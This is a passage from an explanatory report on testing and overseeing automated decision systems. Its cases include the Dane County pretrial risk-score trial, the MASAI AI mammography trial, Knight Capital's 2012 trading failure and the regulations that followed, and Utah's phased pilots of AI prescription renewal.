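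An interim report by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, covered 2,262 arrests from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, which suggests a total of between 5,000 and 6,000. (The figure of 9,574 in Dane County's *Quarterly Report to the Pretrial Subcommittee* counts assessments generated, not cases analysed.)

In January 2024, Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the reports moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. The shift was clear for people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest.

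| Decision for people with a new-arrest score of 5 | Report shown | Report withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes did not lead to better outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with a report and 27% of cases without one. The trial also found no significant difference in missed court dates, new violent offences, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

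Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is slightly stronger than a trial of this size can establish. With 5,500 cases split evenly, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of just over three percentage points in the rate of new criminal activity, so it could easily have missed a fall of one point. Still, the results show no sign of improvement.

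The researchers offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail.

If that estimate is right, the tool had little chance of success. Suppose the report causes 13 people in every 100 to get cash bail instead of a signature bond, as it did among those with a score of 5. If bail deters one in 20 of them, the report prevents less than one offence per 100 people. A more accurate risk score might not help much either, because it would identify the people most likely to offend, and those are not necessarily the people bail would deter.

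The trial also measured how only a few people responded to the tool. When it began, one commissioner handled the vast majority of first hearings. A commissioner who sees the report in half of their cases may learn what produces a high score and apply the same reasoning to the other half, which would make the report's effect look smaller than it is.

The one strong effect in the interim data was that bail types and amounts varied less when the commissioner had the report. A county that values consistency could count this as a benefit, though more uniform decisions are not necessarily better.

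Dane County announced in a December 2019 memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that it would print the report for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The change took effect seven months before the study's interim report and four years before its final one. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the PSA did not bring the hoped-for improvements, but describes the tool as still in use.

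### Whether the commissioner made fewer mistakes

Outcomes might stay the same even if the commissioner became better at judging who needed bail, because bail itself might not work. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined the accuracy of the decisions, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It counted a signature bond for someone who went on to offend as a "false negative", and cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond as a "false positive".

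Nobody can observe the false positives directly, because those people did not get a signature bond. Random assignment still lets researchers calculate the change in the number of false positives, as the following invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows.

| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Given a signature bond | 750 | 730 |
| Given a signature bond and offended | 180 | 165 |
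| Given a signature bond and did not offend | 570 | 565 |

False negatives fall by 15. Because chance decided who was in each group, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If five fewer of them received one, five more must have received needless cash bail. The report has therefore reduced errors by ten per 1,000 people, and researchers do not need to know what any particular person given cash bail would have done. In general:

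change in errors = change in (signature bond and offended) − change in (signature bond and did not offend)

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate. The counts in a longer version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show how the commissioner responded to the recommendations.

| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
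| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail imposed when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail imposed when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail imposed overall | 25% | 26% |

The commissioner agreed with the tool 76% of the time with the report and 70% of the time without seeing it, so the report accounted for only about six percentage points of agreement. An auditor who knew only the 76% figure might suspect rubber-stamping.

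Frequent disagreement is not proof of good oversight either. Even when given the report, the commissioner rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. This shows independence, but Ben-Michael and colleagues did not find that the report made the commissioner better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Following the tool automatically would probably have been worse, because it recommended needless cash bail more often than the commissioner imposed it. For new offences, the commissioner's decisions were clearly better overall if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an offence. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model now far behind the best ones, and its recommendations were also harsher than the commissioner's decisions.

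An earlier analysis of the preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some evidence that the report made decisions more lenient for women regardless of risk and stricter for men the tool rated as risky. The tool does not use sex as an input, so checking its inputs could not have revealed this. An approver who wants to know whether a system treats groups fairly has to compare final decisions across groups as well as scores.

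### Recommendations and predictions in Kentucky

The PSA's predictions may have had little to do with how harsh the recommendations in Dane County were. A local formula converts the scores into recommendations, and the county could have written a more lenient one.

Between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations that Kentucky judges received changed while the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright used this change to show that recommendations affect bail decisions independently of the predictions.

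The effect can also fade. Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky found that release rates changed and then drifted back. A pilot of a few months could capture only the initial change, so an agency should measure decisions again once staff are used to the tool.

### The effort of disagreeing

Officials may accept a recommendation because rejecting it takes longer. Officials using the UK Home Office's old visa tool had this incentive. Over an eight-hour day, the targets in Croydon worked out to less than nine minutes for each green-rated visitor application and about 21 minutes for each red-rated one. An official also needed a manager's approval to grant a red-rated application.

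Requiring extra approval for overrides can be sensible when a mistake would be serious, but the number of overrides then partly measures how much trouble they cause. Officials still granted many red-rated applications, though they may have refused some honest applicants because a grant required another signature.

Before launch, an approver can check whether overriding the system takes more work than agreeing with it by having staff process similar cases both ways and recording the time, forms and signatures each requires. If only an override requires written reasons, a busy official has an incentive to agree. The agency could instead require short reasons for every decision, or for a random sample that includes agreements.

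An institution can also hide the system's recommendation from reviewers, as DWP partly does by mixing random requests with flagged ones. This works when the system only selects cases for review, but it is harder to use when the recommendation is supposed to help the reviewer decide.

### Radiologists working with AI in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested people and software together and then followed patients for two years. Normally two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, made by ScreenPoint Medical.

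In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and some are tumours radiologists missed.

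| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, defined as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its goal, but the reduction could be due to chance. Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title, which is true of the count but suggests a firmer result than the trial produced.

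The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 29% more. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths, so it cannot show how many women benefited.

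A finding of "no difference" can justify adopting a system that saves scarce labour, but it is a poor reason to adopt one that adds work. Even if AI had no effect on interval cancers, it would have been useful in Sweden because it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, and the country is short of breast radiologists. In Dane County, staff had to prepare an extra report for each defendant.

The trial measured only the combined result of radiologists and software, so it does not show how often radiologists corrected the software's mistakes. The combined result is enough evidence for a hospital that uses the same version in the same way, but a hospital that wanted the software to clear low-risk mammograms with no human reader would need new evidence.

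AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. Its headline is misleading, since the AI group had fewer interval cancers. Many Swedish regions had begun to introduce AI-supported screening before the final results appeared in January 2026. They had seen the trial's earlier results on detection and workload, but not its main outcome.

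### Testing the reviewers with known errors

An agency that cannot wait years for outcomes can test its reviewers in a few weeks. It takes old cases with well-established answers, attaches wrong recommendations to some, and mixes the cases into the ordinary workload. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are, and someone must stop decisions on the test cases from taking effect. The agency then counts how many wrong recommendations the reviewers reject.

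The test should include the kinds of errors the system is likely to make. For a program like Robodebt, it would include a debt wrongly calculated from averaged income. A reviewer who sees only the annual total and the calculation will probably approve such a debt, because nothing on the screen reveals the mistake. If reviewers do approve it, the agency would know that it has to give them payslips and that training them to look harder would not help.

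Some reviewers should see the same cases without a recommendation. If reviewers are right 80% of the time on their own but only 60% of the time after seeing a wrong recommendation, the recommendation has misled them. If they do equally badly either way, the cases are probably too hard or the files lack information.

It is also essential to count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, or 500 cases. Reviewers catch 60% of these errors and leave 200. They also wrongly overrule 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which creates 285 new errors. The total is 485, hardly fewer than if nobody had reviewed anything. With error rate *e*, catch rate *k* and wrongful override rate *w*:

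error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

A reviewer who catches most of a system's mistakes can therefore still make decisions worse overall if the system is usually right. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An agency may reasonably accept 285 unnecessary payments to prevent 300 wrongful refusals, so it should report the two kinds of error separately.

The agency should run the test at the normal pace of work and record the time spent on each case. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors with 20 minutes per case may catch far fewer with five. If the agency later raises the daily target, it needs to repeat the test.

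The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, which only just meets an acceptance threshold of "at least half". Planting errors too often could make reviewers unusually suspicious, so a small office may need several months to collect 100 results.

This test cannot replace an outcome trial. Reviewers in Dane County might have spotted every wrong score and passed the test, but the trial could still have found no drop in offending, because bail deterred so few people.

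### When an outcome trial is worth running

Outcome trials are rare partly because few rules require them. Neither the FDA's 510(k) route nor OMB's memo M-25-21 generally requires a trial showing that people fare better.

Trials also take a long time. Dane County assigned cases for two and a half years and followed each person for two more. Greiner and colleagues expected to publish the final report in the summer of 2022, but it came out a year and a half later. The researchers needed records from five county databases, which different offices had built for different purposes.

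They also had to persuade people to take part. The Practice reports that judges wanted reassurance about defendants' rights to due process and equal treatment, and that public defenders worried that an algorithm would replace the judge's discretion. Lawyers often want proof that something works before they try it, although they would get that proof by running a trial.

Withholding a tool from half of the defendants would arguably be unfair if good evidence already showed that it helped. In Dane County nobody knew whether it did, and the defendants whose reports stayed hidden were not measurably worse off. Giving the tool to everyone would have exposed all of them to its possible harms without showing whether there were any.

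An outcome trial is most worthwhile when a system's benefit depends on how people respond to it and mistakes are hard to undo, as in pretrial release. The system also has to stay in use long enough for the results to be useful. Courts were still using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dates from 2013, when results from a trial of it came out in 2024. A developer that replaces its model every few months would do better to run shorter trials of reviewers' decisions and keep tracking what happens to the people affected.

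Many agencies could run a trial with little extra disruption because they cannot introduce a system everywhere at once anyway. They could choose at random which offices start first and use the others for comparison. Dane County had an even simpler option at the end of 2019 because its software was already withholding half of the reports. The county could have left that setting on until the first results arrived.

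## Testing and limiting trading software before release

The Dane County researchers took six and a half years to find out whether a risk score improved outcomes. A trading firm can often tell within a day whether an algorithm is losing money, and a faulty one can do enormous damage in minutes. Financial regulators in the United States and Europe require firms to test their own software, limit the damage it can do and certify their own controls, but have not tried to approve individual algorithms.

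### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It covers trades they make with their own money and trades for customers, including customers who send orders electronically under the broker's identification.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order, sets out the main duties. A broker must have:

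- controls designed to block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- controls designed to block orders that are outside set price or size limits, or that look like duplicates;
- a written description of its controls, and a review of their effectiveness at least once a year;
- a certificate from its chief executive, renewed every year, that the controls comply with the rule.

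With limited exceptions, the broker must also keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, so that customers cannot switch them off. But each broker chooses its own thresholds, and the SEC might not examine whether they were reasonable until something has gone wrong.

### Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each large "parent" order into small "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC traced Knight's 2012 failure to a decision made in 2003. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

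SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anything had restarted Power Peg after that, it would not have stopped sending child orders.

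In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

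After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag started Power Peg. In 45 minutes SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While the router was still trading, technicians searching for the fault removed the new code from the seven working servers, which let orders start Power Peg there too.

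Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

### The controls Knight lacked

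The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have blocked very little. A limit on the total position would have stopped the orders almost immediately. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held them. But it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff watched the positions on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits or raise alarms, and that lagged when trading was heavy.

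Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions. If an automatic limit had stopped the router at $100 million in positions, a 7% loss would have been about $7 million.

The Market Access Rule had applied since July 2011, except for some requirements that applied from that November. The SEC linked each gap in Knight's controls to a requirement already in force.

| What Knight lacked | Duty under the rule |
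|---|---|
| A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | Block erroneous and duplicate orders |
| A firm-wide capital threshold that stopped orders automatically | Block orders that exceed set thresholds |
| A second check on new code, and a retest of old code after changes | Maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | The same general duty |
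| A complete list of its systems and controls | Keep a written description |
| A review that considered a malfunction in SMARS | Review the controls' effectiveness |
| A certificate that the controls complied | Annual certification by the chief executive |

The first two duties are specific enough for a firm to check. The third and fourth gaps are harder to find by reading the rule, which does not mention second technicians or unused code. The SEC inferred those failings from the general duty after the event.

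Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. Because the review covered only existing controls, it could not identify missing ones. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

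In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements beforehand, believing that Knight was following the rule. The controls that they and the chief executive had vouched for in good faith could not stop the router.

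Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released code, set capital thresholds and responded to incidents. This was the first time the SEC required someone outside the firm to examine the controls.

Ordinary tests of the new code would probably not have prevented Knight's loss, because the code worked on every server that had it. A second technician could have found the server that didn't have it. An automatic capital limit would have helped whatever the cause, even one that nobody at Knight had thought of.

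### Regulation SCI

In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI). It requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some large trading platforms to test their systems, prepare for outages and report serious failures to the SEC. These organisations run infrastructure that the whole market shares. A broker's own order router, such as SMARS, generally falls outside the regulation.

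In April 2023, the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to a broader range of important market participants, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Most brokers therefore still rely mainly on the Market Access Rule and their own testing.

### The European trading standard

European regulators wrote more of the testing into law. Their standard, RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and British trading firms assess themselves against it. It requires a firm to complete several steps before releasing an algorithm that executes orders.

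The trading firm first tests the algorithm in an environment separate from the systems it trades with, to check that it does not behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress. The firm then runs a conformance test with the trading venue to confirm that the algorithm reads the venue's data properly and that its orders interact with the venue's matching system as intended. The firm also limits the number of instruments the algorithm may trade, the number, price and value of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it may use. Finally, someone designated by senior management authorises the release.

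Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must automatically block orders that are too large or too far from set prices. The system must also switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This control addresses the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses.

Monitoring systems have to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, SMARS would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, so an alert can only supplement an automatic block. The firm also needs a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders. The function cannot undo completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought before someone used it.

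Every year the firm must stress-test its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests show whether the systems can cope with the load, but not whether an algorithm trades sensibly. The firm's risk managers write an annual validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. No regulator has to approve the report or the algorithm. The rules therefore depend on firms assessing themselves carefully, which some British firms had not done when the FCA checked.

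Firms can apply even detailed rules differently. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' controls on orders. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had built such controls into their trading, but they often ran them differently and not always robustly.

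ESMA's non-binding briefing distinguishes a soft block, which a trader can override, from a hard block, which a trader cannot. Firms may not split a blocked order into smaller pieces to get around a hard block. ESMA also expects firms to add up all the child orders and compare the total with the parent order, to prevent loops. SMARS lacked this check at the time of Knight's failure, more than 13 years before the briefing.

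### Regulation AT and the dispute over source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the later price of something such as wheat or an interest rate. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges to each apply controls to orders. It would also have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC for the first time.

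Firms would also have had to follow rules for developing and testing their software, but the CFTC did not propose to approve algorithms itself. In remarks the CFTC published, Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo welcomed the fact that the proposal "does not require the pre-approval or pre-testing of algorithms".

In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, Giancarlo (2015) objected mainly to a proposed requirement that firms keep their source code in a repository that CFTC or Justice Department staff could inspect at any time and for any reason. At the time, the government needed a subpoena to obtain the code. He argued that code is more sensitive than trading records because it reveals what a firm will do in the future.

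In November 2016 the CFTC revised the proposal, reducing the three levels of controls to two and requiring a vote of the commissioners before staff could see anyone's code. Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal* reports that the chairman, Timothy Massad, called the vote requirement a significant departure from standard practice, since staff normally needed neither a subpoena nor a vote to see the records that registered firms have to keep.

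Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, replied that a vote inside the CFTC gives the code's owner no say, while a subpoena lets the owner challenge the scope, timing and manner of the request. A subpoena also requires a vote of the commissioners, so the new procedure would not have been faster. He doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe, citing the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency.

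His argument about speed is persuasive for investigations after an incident. It is weaker for routine checks, because a regulator trying to find faults early may have no suspected misconduct to investigate. But the code alone might not have revealed the problem at Knight. An examiner would have found nothing wrong with the part of the new code that was missing from the eighth server, and would also have needed to know which version each server was running.

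In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT. Statements attached to its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) show that the disagreement had widened from source code to how detailed the rules should be. Heath Tarbert, then chairman, argued that the proposal would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015. Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, cited Knight and argued that the industry's dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, conceded that some elements "may have been a bridge too far" but valued the attempt to set meaningful risk controls.

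### Principles for exchanges

The CFTC replaced the proposal with three principles that apply to exchanges. The commissioners adopted them by four votes to one on 8 December 2020, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading. It must also apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they are executed, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

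Better Markets, an advocacy group, called the CFTC's principles for electronic trading too imprecise to enforce. The CFTC answered in *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) that it had already punished organisations, including the Options Clearing Corporation in 2019, for breaching similar principles. That case shows that the CFTC can act against an organisation whose controls turn out to be unreasonable, but it is less useful to an exchange deciding beforehand what is reasonable.

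The principles probably changed little at first, because the CFTC believed exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. Behnam asked whether the exercise was more than a formality. He pointed to Eurodollar futures, a market in interest-rate contracts, where message data volume reportedly rose tenfold in the autumn of 2019. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought compulsory message limits could have prevented the episode. A supporter of principles could reply that the exchange fixed the problem without compulsory limits.

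### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models for many decisions, including whom to lend to. Losses from a bad lending model may take years to appear, so a daily loss limit would not catch the problem in time. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on bank models, widely known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. Validators were expected to examine the reasoning behind the model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

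Independent validation of a bank's models comes closer to proof than the trading rules do, because validators ask whether the model is right as well as how much the bank could lose if it is wrong. Knight's reviewers might have benefited from the same independence, since senior staff from the business units approved the compliance reviews of their own areas.

The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for not following it.

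The April guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that bankers have to sort out many of the concerns about agents on their own. If a bank replaced a conventional credit-scoring model with an AI agent, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the agent did the same work. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, but the guidance gives banks no interim standard for agents.

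### AI agents that trade

The main trading rules do not depend on the kind of software. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, other than where to send it. That definition is broad enough to cover an AI agent. The rules still apply if a trader approves each order, because the computer has chosen those features. Software that only suggests an investment to a trader falls outside the definition if no algorithm then executes the order.

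RTS 6 does not specifically mention AI, but ESMA recommends that firms cover it in their annual self-assessments and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA also suggests retesting a system after retraining a machine-learning component. It wants firms to manage the risk that several small adjustments together change how a system behaves, even if none seems important enough to trigger a new test. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

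The US SEC withdrew 14 proposed rules on 12 June 2025, including one on conflicts of interest when brokers and investment advisers use AI, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*. That proposal did not address software malfunctions. The Market Access Rule still applies to orders from an AI agent, because the broker's duty does not depend on whether a person or software decided to trade.

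An agent could still build up too large a total position if each broker sets its limit separately. For example, if an agent trades through five brokers that each limit it to $10 million, it could build up positions of $50 million without breaching any broker's limit. The firm that runs the agent would need its own limit on the total and a way to cut off all five connections at once.

### Why loss limits suit trading

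A limit on losses lets a firm release an algorithm without proving that it trades well. This is reasonable in trading because a firm can measure its positions in money within seconds and add them up. It can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, and a gain on one stock offsets a loss on another. The firm that made the error also bears much of the loss.

Giancarlo argued in 2015 that this last fact gives firms "every economic incentive" to control their risks. Knight had that incentive and still failed to connect its limit to its router. Knight's trades also moved prices for investors who had no say in its controls. So although it is reasonable to expect that the incentive makes firms want working limits, regulators still have good reason to check them.

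The damage that a faulty system does before it stops depends on three quantities:

damage = harm per decision × decisions per day × days before the system stops

Trading limits work mainly by shortening the time a faulty system runs before it is stopped. An automatic check can stop an order router in less than a second because the size of the position is already visible. Hospitals and public agencies often have no comparable signal, because a missed case of eye disease or a needless detention doesn't show up as an error in their records.

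When errors take longer to detect, a limit on volume matters more, but more errors can also occur within the limit before anyone finds them. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. If checking a sample against payslips had taken 12 weeks, the department would have issued 240,000 notices before it had the results. A limit of 500 a week would have reduced that to 6,000, though each false debt would have been just as harmful to the person who received it.

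Netting also fails when the gains and losses belong to different people. If an agency overpays one family by $1,000 and underpays another by the same amount, its accounts balance, but the second family may be unable to pay the rent. Unlike lost money, a month in jail or sight lost to untreated disease cannot be restored.

Shutting down an automated system can itself cause harm, even in trading. Tarbert listed the sudden disappearance of a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell, as a possible disruption. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder. A benefits agency that switches off its payment system may leave people without income unless staff can take over, so it would have to test the manual replacement as well as the off switch.

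An agency can still use part of the method by basing an automatic stop on something it can count quickly. Robodebt's pilots had already shown that few people made contact, so Human Services could have programmed the system to stop raising debts whenever the response rate fell below a preset level. This could have prevented many of the false debts.

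## Releasing in phases and approving later changes

In a phased release, an approver lets a system handle a few cases under close supervision, checks the results, and then allows more cases with less checking. The first months of real use are part of the test. Utah is using phased release for AI that prescribes drugs.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for one company for 12 months while it collects data. The office calls this "regulatory mitigation" and says it is not approval, but a company can't legally start without the waiver. Federal law does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

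The first pilot, Doctronic's, lets an AI renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Its contract was signed in October 2025 and published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A second company, Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's AI write new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review for Nolla, and the other two pilots have the same structure.

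| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| A doctor reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% each month | Monthly |

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription's label. The AI checks a prescription database for a newer version, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

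Doctronic's evidence beforehand was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. Company founders co-wrote the study. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, so the study was only indirect evidence for renewals.

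The contract requires monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm that Doctronic learns of. Doctronic must protect the state against legal claims, but the contract does not require it to carry insurance. The state also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, though patients can still sue. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), goes further by forbidding terms of service that limit the company's liability for harm.

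### What an error-free run can prove

Suppose doctors review the first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that is wrong 3% of the time would get through 100 cases without an error about one time in 20. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of cases, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a simple rule for the highest error rate that remains plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

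upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Cases reviewed without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Nolla can therefore move to weekly samples after reviewers find no errors, even if its true error rate is as high as 0.6%. At that rate, about 60 of every 10,000 prescriptions its AI writes would be wrong. That may be tolerable if a wrong prescription usually means a cream that irritates someone's skin. But Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. For such drugs, an approver might want to rule out a serious error rate of even one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 reviewed cases with no serious error.

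Neither company's early phases come close to 30,000 reviews, and sampling adds reviews slowly. If doctors review 10% of Doctronic's renewals after the first 1,250 patients, the company would have to process nearly 290,000 more renewals to reach that number. A sample can also miss individual errors. If the AI makes five serious errors in a month, a random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one. The state would have to learn of any errors the sample missed from patients, pharmacists or hospitals.

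The rule applies only if reviewers find no errors. One error in 500 cases raises the upper bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error and that the cases are independent. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that many patients soon return to renew a second or third drug. If the AI has misjudged a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake each time, so three requests from one patient are less informative than three from different patients. Legion's quota counts requests, while Doctronic's counts patients, which partly avoids this problem.

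### When the early cases are too easy

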